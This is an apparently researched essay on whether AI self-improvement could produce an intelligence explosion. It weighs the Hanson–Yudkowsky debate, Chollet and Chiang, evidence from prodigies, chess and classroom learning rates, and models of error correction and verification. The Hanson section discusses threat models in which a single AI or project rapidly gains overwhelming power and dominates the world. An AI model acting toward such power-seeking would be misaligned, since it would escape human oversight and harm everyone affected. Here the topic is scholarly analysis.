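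Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results without seeing the papers, and the people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could set up the necessary software but did badly at nearly everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept using approaches that had clearly failed.

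This finding applies to particular agents and may not last. Narayanan's own research on agents found weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he thinks developers might overcome them in the near future. He sees a deeper problem in everyone using similar models, because individual researchers can then produce more while the field as a whole explores fewer ideas.

Developers do not have to keep the loop closed, though. They can combine models with different training, and the agents learn something new from each experiment. A lot of AI research is also easy to grade automatically. For example, a program can measure how much compute a new training method needs to reach a given score, so a loop limited to such work could still greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Salvaggio's argument is strongest for research whose value nobody can score quickly, or where the score is misleading,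 as it was when Anthropic's agents worked on weak supervision.

### Hanson's case against a single runaway system

Robin Hanson's side of the 2008 debate was mainly about whether one AI could leave everyone else behind. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them only to make better tools, and plans to emerge once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought most of the value in innovation came from many small improvements, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. By his count, mutual improvement had sharply and lastingly raised the world's growth rate only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

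He also distrusted equations that go to infinity. Dozens of things affect growth, and many of them speed one another up, yet overall growth is usually just exponential. Anyone who models only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily predict an explosion.

Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, so there must be plenty of room for improvement. He guessed that scientists could do the thinking part of their work at least a thousand times faster if they stopped chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone how to make a car. Hanson was right, since a visible flaw shows that an improvement exists but not that it is easy to find.

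Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, from 2023, Hanson still put the chance of such a scenario at much less than 1%, because it requires a technology that arrives in one large jump, improves abilities across the board and stays secret inside one project, each of which is rare. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a book extract in which Hanson likens brains to cities and economies, where many useful details matter more than the overall plan. The AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang make related arguments based on how much people's abilities depend on the society around them.

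The best reply to Hanson's argument is that a company running hundreds of thousands of automated researchers could make many of the small improvements itself. The industry is already quite concentrated, and by Lambert's count only two or three laboratories have the best models. Given Hanson's argument, it is still very unlikely that an obscure project would take over the world from a basement, and there is good reason to expect rivals to copy whatever the leader discovers.

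But it doesn't rule out a whole industry accelerating together, and Hanson expects something like that. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a roughly ten-year transition sometime in the next few centuries. After that, the economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

### Feedback loops and their limits

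Feedback loops are common, but something eventually stops nearly all of them. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, but teaching has not improved explosively. A forest fire spreads faster as it grows, until it runs out of trees. A manufacturer that spends $4 million on research to save $200,000 a year takes twenty years to recover the money, so the savings cannot pay for faster and faster rounds of research. Growth of this kind often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. AI progress might flatten for lack of chips, training data or easy improvements, or because intelligence gets harder to increase.

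This argument is a good answer to the claim that a self-improvement loop automatically leads to an explosion, but it does not establish at what level of ability progress would level off. Human ability is not a natural ceiling for every skill, since Go programs have surpassed the best players. Yudkowsky also believed in a limit, but he expected self-improvement to increase a system's ability vastly, until it was close to the limits of its hardware. The fact that no earlier loop has destroyed the world is not reassuring either, because nobody would be alive to discuss it if one had.

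Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, people who predict a catastrophe must also explain how less powerful systems could overcome humanity, why rivals and governments would not respond in time, and why prevention can't be left to later generations who will know more. These demands are reasonable if AI progress never accelerates, or if it levels off at about the human level. They are much less persuasive if progress levels off only once machines are a thousand times as capable as people. Even a short acceleration could cause trouble if safety testing and legislation didn't keep up.

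## What human prodigies show about fast learning

Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his advanced mathematics alone in southern India, from a book that listed thousands of results with few proofs. By his mid-twenties he was finding theorems that were new to the best mathematicians in Cambridge. John von Neumann did important work in pure mathematics, quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. Both had brains built from the same kind of cells as everyone else's, but they learned far faster than most other mathematicians.

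People who expect rapid gains from self-improvement see cases like these as evidence that the way a learner is organised strongly affects how much time, practice or data it needs to reach a given level of skill. If so, engineers might make AI systems learn much faster without building bigger computers. Sceptics ask why none of these prodigies used their intelligence to become even more intelligent.

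### The chimpanzee comparison

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky puts less weight on prodigies than on the gap between species. People share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, but only people have walked on the Moon. He argues that human minds are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the genes because of that ability. He concludes that nearly everyone must have the same complex mental machinery, and that Einstein could have differed from his neighbours only in relatively small adjustments to it.

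Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* bases another argument on the growth of the human brain. A bigger brain uses more energy, so natural selection favours one only if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because evolution was also improving how brains worked. If AI is similar, better algorithms would make each additional chip more useful.

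The inference is reasonable, but the growth has other possible explanations. A richer diet might have made large brains easier to sustain, and life in larger groups might have made them more useful. The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't separate the effects of brains from those of culture. People ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours but didn't build rockets. Knowledge gathered since then accounts for much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer, although a chimpanzee could not have used it.

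The comparison between apes and humans is good evidence that a fairly modest change in a brain's design can bring a very large change in ability. It is much weaker evidence about whether a mind could find such a change for itself, because the human brain evolved over millions of years and was not designed by apes.

### Why very intelligent people have not become more intelligent

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, uses people with very high IQs as evidence against such an explosion. If achievement depended mainly on the brain, Chollet argued, these people would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. A gifted child born ten thousand years ago would have had no books and perhaps a language of fewer than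 5,000 words. Similarly, he thought a superhuman AI in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

The writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in the *New Yorker* in 2021. Very intelligent people have no known way to make others as intelligent as themselves, let alone more so. If the argument for an explosion applied to people, a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350, and Chiang saw no reason to believe that intelligence works this way. He also considered an AI with the ability of an average programmer, running a hundred times as fast for a year. He compared this to locking an average person in a room for a century with nothing to do but one programming task, which seems unlikely to produce a breakthrough.

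*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, objects that steps of 50 IQ points make recursive self-improvement sound less plausible than it is. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might produce a student with 301, and fifty such steps would reach 350. But smaller steps don't help if nobody knows how to take the first one, or if each becomes harder than the last.

The reply has a better answer to Chiang's doubt that intelligent systems have hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding the whole system. Developers have made machine learning models much more capable by using more compute, without understanding the resulting networks, whereas people can't attach a second brain to their own. This answers Chiang's general point, though adding compute takes chips and electricity.

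Yudkowsky answers Chollet by quoting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who responded "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three solved problems that had defeated everyone else. Yudkowsky adds that none of them had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. Such a brain might be able to do extraordinary things, but von Neumann could have been exactly as impressive whether or not that is true. We therefore can't tell from his achievements what such a brain could do, just as someone who had seen only the cleverest chimpanzees couldn't have told whether a primate would ever reach the Moon.

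Yudkowsky is right that von Neumann's abilities set no limit for machines. Chollet is right that a mind needs something to learn from, although developers already give language models enormous amounts of text. To discover something that nobody has written down, a model still has to run experiments or work out the answer, and its circumstances may limit it in that work as they limit people.

### Brains that nobody can edit or copy

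Chollet also called science the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists use discoveries to build better tools, which lead to more discoveries, yet he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that scientific progress had been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers had grown exponentially. He explained in *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, that improving one part of a system tends to make another part the bottleneck.

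Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent history of science but blamed bureaucracy, which he thought would not hold back a single unified AI. He gave little evidence for this. His more convincing answer was that people can't copy what they know into a newborn's brain.

People can't edit their brains. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, notes that human engineers cannot take a powerful algorithm from an AI and put it into their own neurons. Even if von Neumann had discovered a better way for a brain to store what it learns, he could not have installed it in himself, made a thousand copies of his improved brain and set them all to work on the next improvement. AI developers can do the equivalent with a model, at least when they know which change to make.

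Human prodigies seem to me poor evidence against machine self-improvement, mainly because they never had the chance to try it. We would expect to see no runaway geniuses whether or not the process would work in machines. For the same reason, prodigies can't be used as evidence that it would work. Von Neumann is the nearest thing to an example, because he helped design early computers, which engineers used to design better ones. But that loop involved thousands of other people, took decades, and never made von Neumann himself a faster learner.

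Copying an AI doesn't remove every limit on learning speed. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later studied the brain, objected that intelligent machines, like people, would need training in each field, and that training takes time. The reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is that copies could pool their lessons. This would help a great deal with lessons that don't depend on one another, but even a thousand copies can't design a follow-up experiment until they have the first results.

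Yudkowsky himself expected large losses of this kind. He imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold, but not the outside world, and guessed that progress might become only 50 times as fast. He thought that making computers a thousand times faster, but not the researchers, would probably speed up progress at most fivefold. In the first case, he expected bottlenecks to absorb 95% of the speedup and still expected very rapid progress.

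### How long chess players take to reach master level

The evidence about Ramanujan and von Neumann is anecdotal, and neither man recorded how many hours he practised. Chess gives better evidence because it has an objective rating system and many players can estimate how much they have practised.

In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. The players who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average, but the fastest needed about 3,000 and the slowest more than 23,000, nearly eight times as many. Several others had spent more than 20,000 hours on chess without becoming masters, according to *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*.

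Practice did help. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reports a correlation of 0.42 between hours of practice and chess rating among 90 members of the club. Squaring the correlation shows that practice accounts for about 18% of the variance in ratings. Some of the rest is measurement error, because people misremember their hours and ratings fluctuate. If each measure had a reliability of 0.8, for instance, the corrected correlation would be about 0.53 and practice would account for about 28% of the variance, which still leaves most of it unexplained.

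A 2014 review by Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found a similar pattern in other fields. Differences in deliberate practice accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in performance in games, about a fifth in music and in sport, around a twentieth in education, and hardly any in the professions. These figures describe differences between people who had mostly practised already, so they don't mean that someone could become a concert pianist with three-quarters less practice.

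Natural talent doesn't account for all of the unexplained part, either. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, which defends the importance of practice, points out that the quality and type of practice change greatly as a performer develops. Performers at international level have often accumulated between 3,000 and 40,000 hours in their field. An hour spent with a good teacher on a known weakness may be worth many hours of casual games, but a simple total counts every hour the same.

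Magnus Carlsen's success at chess is hard to explain by hours of practice alone. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* compares him with the ten players ranked just below him when he was world champion. He learned the rules at five but only began to play seriously at eight, and these rivals had on average at least 6.6 more years of practice. Better books, chess programs and databases for younger players probably explain part of how he surpassed his rivals with less practice, though other players of his age had the same tools.

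Whether the fast players had better brains or practised better matters little for AI, because the first suggests that developers might improve the design of the learner and the second that they might improve its training. Either way, an eightfold difference among human players suggests that slower learners are far from the limit of what is possible. We can't infer that developers will find an eightfold improvement in machines, because their learning methods may be less efficient than people's, or inefficient in different ways.

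### Similar learning rates among students

Ken Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set out to find fast learners and discover what they did differently, according to the university's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*. Instead, they reported in 2023 that students learn at "astonishingly" similar rates. Their study covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students of mathematics, science, language and computing, from elementary school to college. All the students used educational software, most of which gave immediate feedback.

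Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe the model behind this result. In simplified form, for one student practising one skill, it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

Here p is the student's probability of answering correctly on the first try. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which rises from about 0.6 when p is 65% to about 1.4 when p is 80%. The learning rate is how much each attempt adds to the log-odds. The model lets the starting level and the learning rate vary by student and by skill.

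A typical student started at about 65% and needed around seven attempts to reach 80%. Students' starting levels differed greatly. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. Students at the same two percentiles for learning rate needed eight and seven attempts, respectively.

Other data sets give similar results. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali applied the model to more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by the researchers' employer, Carnegie Learning. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate ranged from about 4% of the average rate in one topic to about 26% in another. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online college chemistry course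 and found that students' learning rates hardly depended on how well prepared they were in mathematics, although their starting knowledge varied widely.

These results depend on which attempts the researchers include. Lee and colleagues reran Koedinger's model on 26 of the original 27 data sets. In the 20 where they could make the comparison, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill barely changed the variation in starting levels but raised the standard deviation of the learning rates by a median of 118%. They could separate short practice sequences from long ones in nine data sets, and learning rates varied more in the short sequences in all nine.

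One likely reason is that people usually improve quickly at first and more slowly later, so a straight line fitted to forty attempts is less steep than one fitted to the first five. Another is that many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill. A fast learner may supply only a few attempts, while a struggling one supplies dozens and has much more influence on the estimates. In one college data set, 16% of the sequences contained 80% of the observations. Lee and colleagues don't try to settle which explanation matters most.

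Students' learning rates can differ widely. In the short sequences from a college computer science course, the average learning rate was 0.266 and the standard deviation was 0.114, so a student one standard deviation above average would learn about two and a half times as fast per attempt as a student one standard deviation below. Students may still vary more in where they start than in how fast they learn, as the original study found, but it no longer looks safe to say that they all learn at nearly the same rate.

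### Whether the chess and classroom results conflict

Gobet and Campitelli counted all the hours that players needed to reach an expert level, whereas Koedinger's learning rate is how much a student who has already had some instruction gains from one more attempt at a narrow skill.

In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak gives the example of two students who have just seen a new type of problem explained. One understands almost immediately, starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four questions. The other partly understands, starts at 55% and needs 13 questions to reach 80%. Most people would say the first student learns faster. But the model gives them learning rates of about 0.08 and 0.09, respectively, because it counts everything they gained from the explanation as part of their starting level.

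Koedinger's team interpreted the starting level as prior knowledge. Some of it surely is, since students who have met fractions before will find the next lesson on fractions easier. Skycak, a mathematics teacher, argues that some of it is the ability to learn more from an explanation and apply it more widely. He describes a gifted student who did about 400 calculus problems and got the top mark of 5 in an Advanced Placement exam. His class of five, who had learned the earlier material thoroughly, did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6. This is an anecdote about six students, but such a difference would largely not show up in Koedinger's model.

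Skycak also says that students at the 75th percentile learn 1.5 to 2 times as fast per question as those at the 25th. The medians Lee and colleagues report suggest a ratio closer to 1.2, so his point about the explanation is stronger than his estimate of the gap.

We can check roughly whether these differences could produce the eightfold gap in chess. If becoming an expert simply meant learning a thousand small skills, and one person needed seven attempts at each while another needed eight, the slower person would need only about 14% more practice. But if the starting levels partly reflect how much people learn from explanations, the relevant numbers may be closer to four attempts and 13, and the slower person would need more than three times as much practice. This compares only the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the fastest and slowest masters in Buenos Aires were presumably much further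 apart. People also forget at different speeds, which would matter much more over ten years of chess than in one topic in a tutoring program.

The students also received a planned series of questions with hints and corrections, while the chess players had to decide what to study and find many of their own mistakes. Good teaching may reduce the differences between learners by doing some of that work for the slower ones. People could therefore learn small skills at fairly similar rates under good instruction and still become experts at very different speeds.

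### What becomes of early prodigies

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) gathered evidence on nearly 35,000 adults who reached international level in fields including science, music, sport and chess. They found that the top young performers and the top adults were mostly different people. If fast learners kept getting faster, we might instead expect the best children to pull further ahead as they grew up.

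Only 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors also did so as adults, and only 28% of international adult athletes had done so as juniors. In a group of 100 international juniors, 18 would therefore compete internationally as adults. Those 18 would make up 28% of the adult group, which would number about 64. The two groups would contain 146 different people, of whom about 12% belong to both. Measured the same way, the overlap between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten was also little more than 10%.

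Early success is still a good sign. Athletes who reached international junior championships had about 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching the senior ones. They were a minority of successful adults because so few athletes had reached the junior championships.

The overlap in chess was also bound to be low, because 77 children appeared in the under-14 top ten between 2001 and 2006, but only 26 players held a place in the adult top ten between 2015 and 2024. Most of the children would have missed the adult top ten even if they had all kept learning extremely fast.

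A more surprising claim is that the best adult performers had often been worse when young than those who ended up just below them. On average, chess players who reached the world's top three as adults had peak ratings 48 Elo points higher than those who reached fourth to tenth place, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. Future Nobel laureates also accumulated citations more slowly at first than nominees who never won.

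Critics think this may result from how researchers choose their samples. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's argument that early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the whole population but negatively correlated among the elite. Suppose a national squad accepts people who were outstanding juniors or are outstanding adults. Members who were mediocre juniors must then be outstanding now, while some who were outstanding juniors may now be only good. Within the squad, weaker junior performance will seem to predict stronger adult performance. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a similar criticism of research on expertise in general.

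Güllich and colleagues considered two other statistical explanations, a narrow range of ability among the elite and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, and argued that neither would reverse the relationship. The kind of selection Nivard describes could reverse it. Such selection explains the chess result less well, because a world ranking depends on current results, not on how a player did at 14. But the chess comparison includes only 24 players, too few to support a general rule about learning.

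The safer conclusion is that an early lead often doesn't last. Injuries, loss of interest and differences in physical growth all contribute, and none has a close equivalent in AI. Still, if fast learning reliably made people learn even faster, many more early leaders should have stayed ahead despite these other factors.

### From fast learning to faster learning

Even the fastest human learners usually slow down as they master a skill. Psychologists have known for decades that learning curves flatten with practice, and they disagree mainly about the exact shape. A player who reaches master level in 3,000 hours instead of 23,000 has learned nearly eight times as fast, but the next 3,000 hours will normally bring a smaller improvement.

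The flattening applies to learning one skill, but people can also become better at learning in general. Güllich and colleagues found that top performers had often practised more widely when they were young. World-class athletes had spent an average of nine years in two other sports, and Nobel laureates had worked or studied outside their own field more often than scientists who won only national awards. One explanation they propose, the enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis, is that varied experience makes people better at later learning.

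If this is right, it is a human form of method improvement, but the reported effects are modest. The very best performers had practised more widely than those just below them by about half a standard deviation, and the evidence doesn't establish that wider practice caused their success. Learning to read is a clearer example. It helps a child learn almost everything else, but only once. The next large gain has to come from a different discovery, such as writing things down to save memory or using mathematics to check an argument, and humanity took thousands of years to make the discoveries we now teach.

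Prodigies support one part of the argument for rapid gains. Learners with very similar brains can differ several times over in how much practice they need, so it is plausible that developers could find large improvements in how machines learn. For those improvements to keep coming faster, a system that learned more quickly would also have to find the next improvement more quickly, by enough to make up for the easy ones already having been found. Prodigies provide no evidence on whether this would happen, because none has been in a position to test it.

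## Whether better error correction makes learning faster

The argument for rapid gains assumes that a system learns faster as it gets better at correcting mistakes. Sceptics can object that these are separate abilities. An editor who catches every slip in a manuscript may be no quicker than anyone else at learning French. An AI model that reliably repairs its own programs may likewise need as much practice to learn a new programming language as a model that can't.

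Correcting a mistake is only part of learning from it. The learner has to make a mistake it can learn from, notice it and find its cause. It then has to change in a way that carries over to new cases without undoing what it already got right.

The model that drops the last example in every batch of data may not notice its mistake unless a test counts the examples, because one missing example hardly affects the trained network. The cause might be a loop that stops one step too early. If the model learns only to add one to that particular loop, the lesson will not help it elsewhere. If it learns how the programming language counts, it will avoid the same mistake in many other programs. But learning to add one to every loop will make it break programs that it used to write correctly.

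The slowest step limits the speed of learning, as when finding a model's faults takes a day but training its successor takes three months. This is true even when the steps run at the same time. If a model practises for 20 hours before making an informative mistake, there is a new mistake to learn from only every 20 hours, even if another copy needs just minutes to find the cause and train on the result.

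Steps can also fail. A learner that notices half of its mistakes, finds the cause of 80% of those, and makes a change that carries over in half of those cases will learn from 20% of its mistakes. Finding every cause would raise that to 25%, while noticing every mistake would raise it to 40%. Most of the tutoring software in Koedinger's study detected students' mistakes for them.

### A simple model of repeated correction

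Some arithmetic shows how far better correction can take a learner. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong. On each pass, the learner has a chance p of fixing each wrong answer and a chance q of spoiling each right one. Its next error rate is:

(1 − p)e + q(1 − e)

After a round of correction, the learner's wrong answers are the ones it failed to fix plus the right ones it spoiled. If it starts with 40 wrong answers in every hundred, fixes half of the wrong ones (p = 0.5) and spoils 5% of the right ones (q = 0.05), it fixes 20 and spoils 3, leaving 23 wrong. If p and q stay the same, further rounds lower the error rate toward q / (p + q), or about 9%, where the learner spoils as many answers as it fixes.

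| Chance of fixing an error (p) | Chance of spoiling a right answer (q) | Start | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 40% | 33% | 28% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 40% | 23% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 40% | 22% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Better correction speeds up learning in this example. The learner with p = 0.25 needs four passes to do what the learner with p = 0.5 does in one, and it ends up with nearly twice the error rate.

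But the improvement doesn't compound. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the error rate falls by 17 percentage points on the first pass, then by about 8, then by about 3. Because p is a probability, it can double only once more, to 1, which would lower the floor from 9% to about 5%. Halving q would have the same effect, because the floor depends only on the ratio of q to p. A learner that starts below its floor gets worse, so an initial error rate of 5% would rise to about 7% after one pass.

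*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for language models that recheck their own answers. The equation closely predicted how accuracy changed over five rounds. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the result supports using the equation for answer correction, but not for learning. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also treats the two chances separately.

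Keeping p constant in the equation is probably too generous, since a learner usually fixes its easiest mistakes first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. In that paper, GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, was better at correcting itself than a stronger model from DeepSeek. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of the DeepSeek model's, which were more often mistakes in logic or in setting up the problem.

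A commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* points out that a designer can be better at a given task without finding its own next task easier. Suppose the difficulty of building a system of intelligence y, for a designer of intelligence x, is exp(y² − x²). A level 2 designer then finds a level 3 system about 20 times easier to build than a level 1 designer would, but still about seven times as hard as the level 1 designer found building level 2. The formula is made up, but a learner could similarly become much better at fixing any particular mistake and still take longer over each new one.

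Since p has a ceiling, learning can keep speeding up only if something else improves. Passes could get shorter, which would reduce the generation time. The learner could move on to harder problems, where it has more mistakes to fix. Or it could find better methods, such as a training procedure that helps it generalize more from each mistake.

### How difficult practice should be

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) calculates how often a learner should be wrong to learn fastest. It covers tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. The learners in the study adjust themselves slightly after each attempt in whatever direction reduces errors, much as a neural network does in training.

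In the model, the learner sees the true evidence mixed with random noise, and it makes a mistake when the noise outweighs the evidence. Learning reduces the noise. The error rate depends only on β × Δ, where β is the learner's precision (one divided by the typical size of the noise) and Δ is the strength of the evidence.

A little more precision barely helps on a very easy problem, which the learner will get right anyway, or on a very hard one, where it remains close to guessing. Extra precision reduces errors most when β × Δ = 1, meaning that the evidence is as strong as the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the learner is then wrong 15.87% of the time. By the same formula, a learner that is wrong 40% or only 2% of the time improves about 40% as fast as it would at 15.87%.

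Wilson and colleagues tested this in computer simulations. In one, a two-layer neural network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, or into those above and below five. The researchers held its error rate during training at various levels between 5% and 30%, and this changed its accuracy on new images by around 10%. The best level was close to the predicted one.

They didn't test people or animals, and the exact figure depends on their assumptions. With other kinds of noise, the best error rate rises to 18% or 25%. A learner that remembers every example perfectly and combines them all by the rules of probability has no best rate, because the order of the examples doesn't affect what it learns. Developers of language models therefore have no particular reason to aim for 16% errors. The general idea that practice should be neither too easy nor too hard is more useful, and it is why the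 model in the first section's example chose problems that it solved only some of the time.

Learning doesn't accelerate even when the problems are well chosen. Wilson and colleagues found that at the best error rate, precision grows only as the square root of practice time, so each doubling of precision takes four times as much practice as the one before. Progress is far slower if the problems never get harder, because the learner runs short of mistakes to learn from. A learner that starts at 16% errors and doubles its precision will get only about 2% of the same problems wrong.

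### Why practice brings smaller and smaller gains

In 1981 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that one law describes how people speed up with practice on every kind of task. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, give it as:

T = B × N^(−a)

Here T is the time a person takes on attempt number N, B is the time for the first attempt, and a sets how quickly the person improves. If a were 0.3, halving the time would take ten times as many attempts. Someone who had made 1,000 attempts would need a total of 10,000 to become twice as fast, and 100,000 to double their speed again.

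In their example experiment, a person had ten lights and ten buttons and had to press the buttons that matched whichever lights came on. There were 1,023 possible combinations, and performance followed the law for more than 75,000 trials. The law describes how fast people do something they can already do correctly, so it isn't direct evidence about how they correct errors. But it does show that improvement can continue for a very long time while getting steadily slower.

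Rosenbloom and Newell explained the slowdown by supposing that people learn patterns, or "chunks", at a constant average rate. Small patterns come up more often than large ones. A given setting of two of the lights appears in about a quarter of the trials, compared with about one in a thousand for a given setting of all ten. On this theory, practised people learn new patterns as fast as ever, but the patterns left to learn are useful less often.

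If the theory is right, a machine could avoid part of the slowdown by generating rare cases to practise on. This practice would help little with the lights, because rare combinations seldom come up even after someone has learned them. It would help more with rare cases that matter a great deal, such as faults that crash a large training run.

A new method can also restart progress. People who repeat the same sums get much faster when they begin to remember the answers instead of calculating them, though their improvement then slows again. For learning to keep accelerating, learners would have to find new methods faster than the gains from the old ones ran out.

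### Mistakes that people are sure about

*The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) describes an experiment the pair published in 2001, which tested whether the mistakes learners are most confident about are the hardest to correct. Participants answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. Later they answered some of the questions again.

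The result was the opposite of what Butterfield and Metcalfe expected. Participants corrected 87% of the mistakes they had made with high confidence, 81% of those with medium confidence, and 61% of those with low confidence. These figures come from only the 23 people who had made mistakes at all three levels, but other researchers have also found this "hypercorrection effect".

Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. In two further experiments, Butterfield and Metcalfe played tones while showing the correct answers. Participants missed more tones when the answer contradicted something they had been sure of, presumably because the answer held their attention. They may also have partly known the answer already. According to *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors*, people who had made a confident mistake were more likely to choose correctly on a second guess.

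This lends some support to the argument for rapid gains, because it suggests that a learner can quickly fix even firmly held mistakes once it knows about them. But the experimenters told participants which answers were wrong and gave them the right ones. Without that feedback, people have little reason to check an answer they feel sure of, especially since 89% of the high-confidence answers in the 2001 experiment were right. An AI without such feedback would first have to find its own mistakes.

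The corrections didn't erase the mistakes from memory, either. At the retest, participants wrote three possible answers and marked the one they thought correct. Their original mistake was among the three 77% of the time when they had been very confident of it, and 51% of the time when they had been less confident. Butler, Fazio and Marsh found that the effect lasted a week but some of the old mistakes came back (*The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*).

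False corrections are a further danger. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, gave some participants false feedback. After a confident mistake, people were especially likely to remember the feedback, even if it was false. But after a correct answer, greater confidence didn't make them more likely to remember false feedback. Metcalfe and Eich concluded that people have some sense of whether an answer is true beyond the confidence they report. This may give them some protection against replacing correct answers with false ones. A neural network's training program has no such protection built in, because it adjusts the weights towards whatever answer the developers have marked as correct.

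### Feedback that makes performance worse

Even accurate feedback often makes people perform worse. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 review, the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effects from studies in which people were told how well they were doing a task. On average, feedback improved performance enough to move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But more than a third of the effects were negative, and neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism explained this.

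Some of the harm may come from embarrassment or lost motivation, which don't affect a training program. Other possible causes would affect machines too. A learner can't tell from a score of 60% which answers were wrong, let alone why. As the equation shows, a correction process that helps a beginner can also make an expert worse, because the expert has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

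The review is good evidence against assuming that more correction always means more learning, though it covers many kinds of feedback and does not test the equation.

### What a machine could do differently

People who expect rapid gains can reply that many of these limits are specific to human learners. A machine can generate harder problems as soon as the old ones become easy, so it need never run out of mistakes to learn from. Thousands of copies can practise at the same time. People forget corrections, but developers can record every one and use it to train every later model.

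Parallel practice is a strong answer to the flattening curves. If each doubling of precision takes four times as much practice, a developer with four times as many copies of a model can complete that practice in the same number of days. This works only while the supply of chips grows as fast as the amount of practice needed. Identical copies will also tend to miss the same mistakes, and adding more doesn't help if none can detect the error.

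A stored correction can still be lost, because training a neural network on new material can damage its older skills. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, and they can go back to the previous version if a new one does worse. Both methods reduce q in the equation. If developers could reject every harmful change, the error rate would have no floor, as in the last row of the table. Yang and colleagues found that language models approached 100% accuracy when a perfect checker stopped them from changing right answers.

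The reply is therefore sound when the verifier is nearly perfect, but much weaker when the verifier makes mistakes, even at a constant rate.

A verifier has to become more reliable as the learner improves, because otherwise more of its rejections will be false alarms. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. If a learner gets 400 answers in a thousand wrong, the verifier rejects 360 of them along with 30 right answers, so only about 8% of its rejections are false alarms. When the learner gets just 10 in a thousand wrong, the verifier rejects 9 of those and about 50 right answers. About 85% of its rejections are then false alarms, and a learner that acted on them would mostly be changing right answers.

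*ExeCRE* (2026), a study of AI models that correct their own code, describes a false alarm of this kind. A solution to a programming problem passed both the public tests and a hidden set, but failed additional tests generated with the help of an unreliable reference program.

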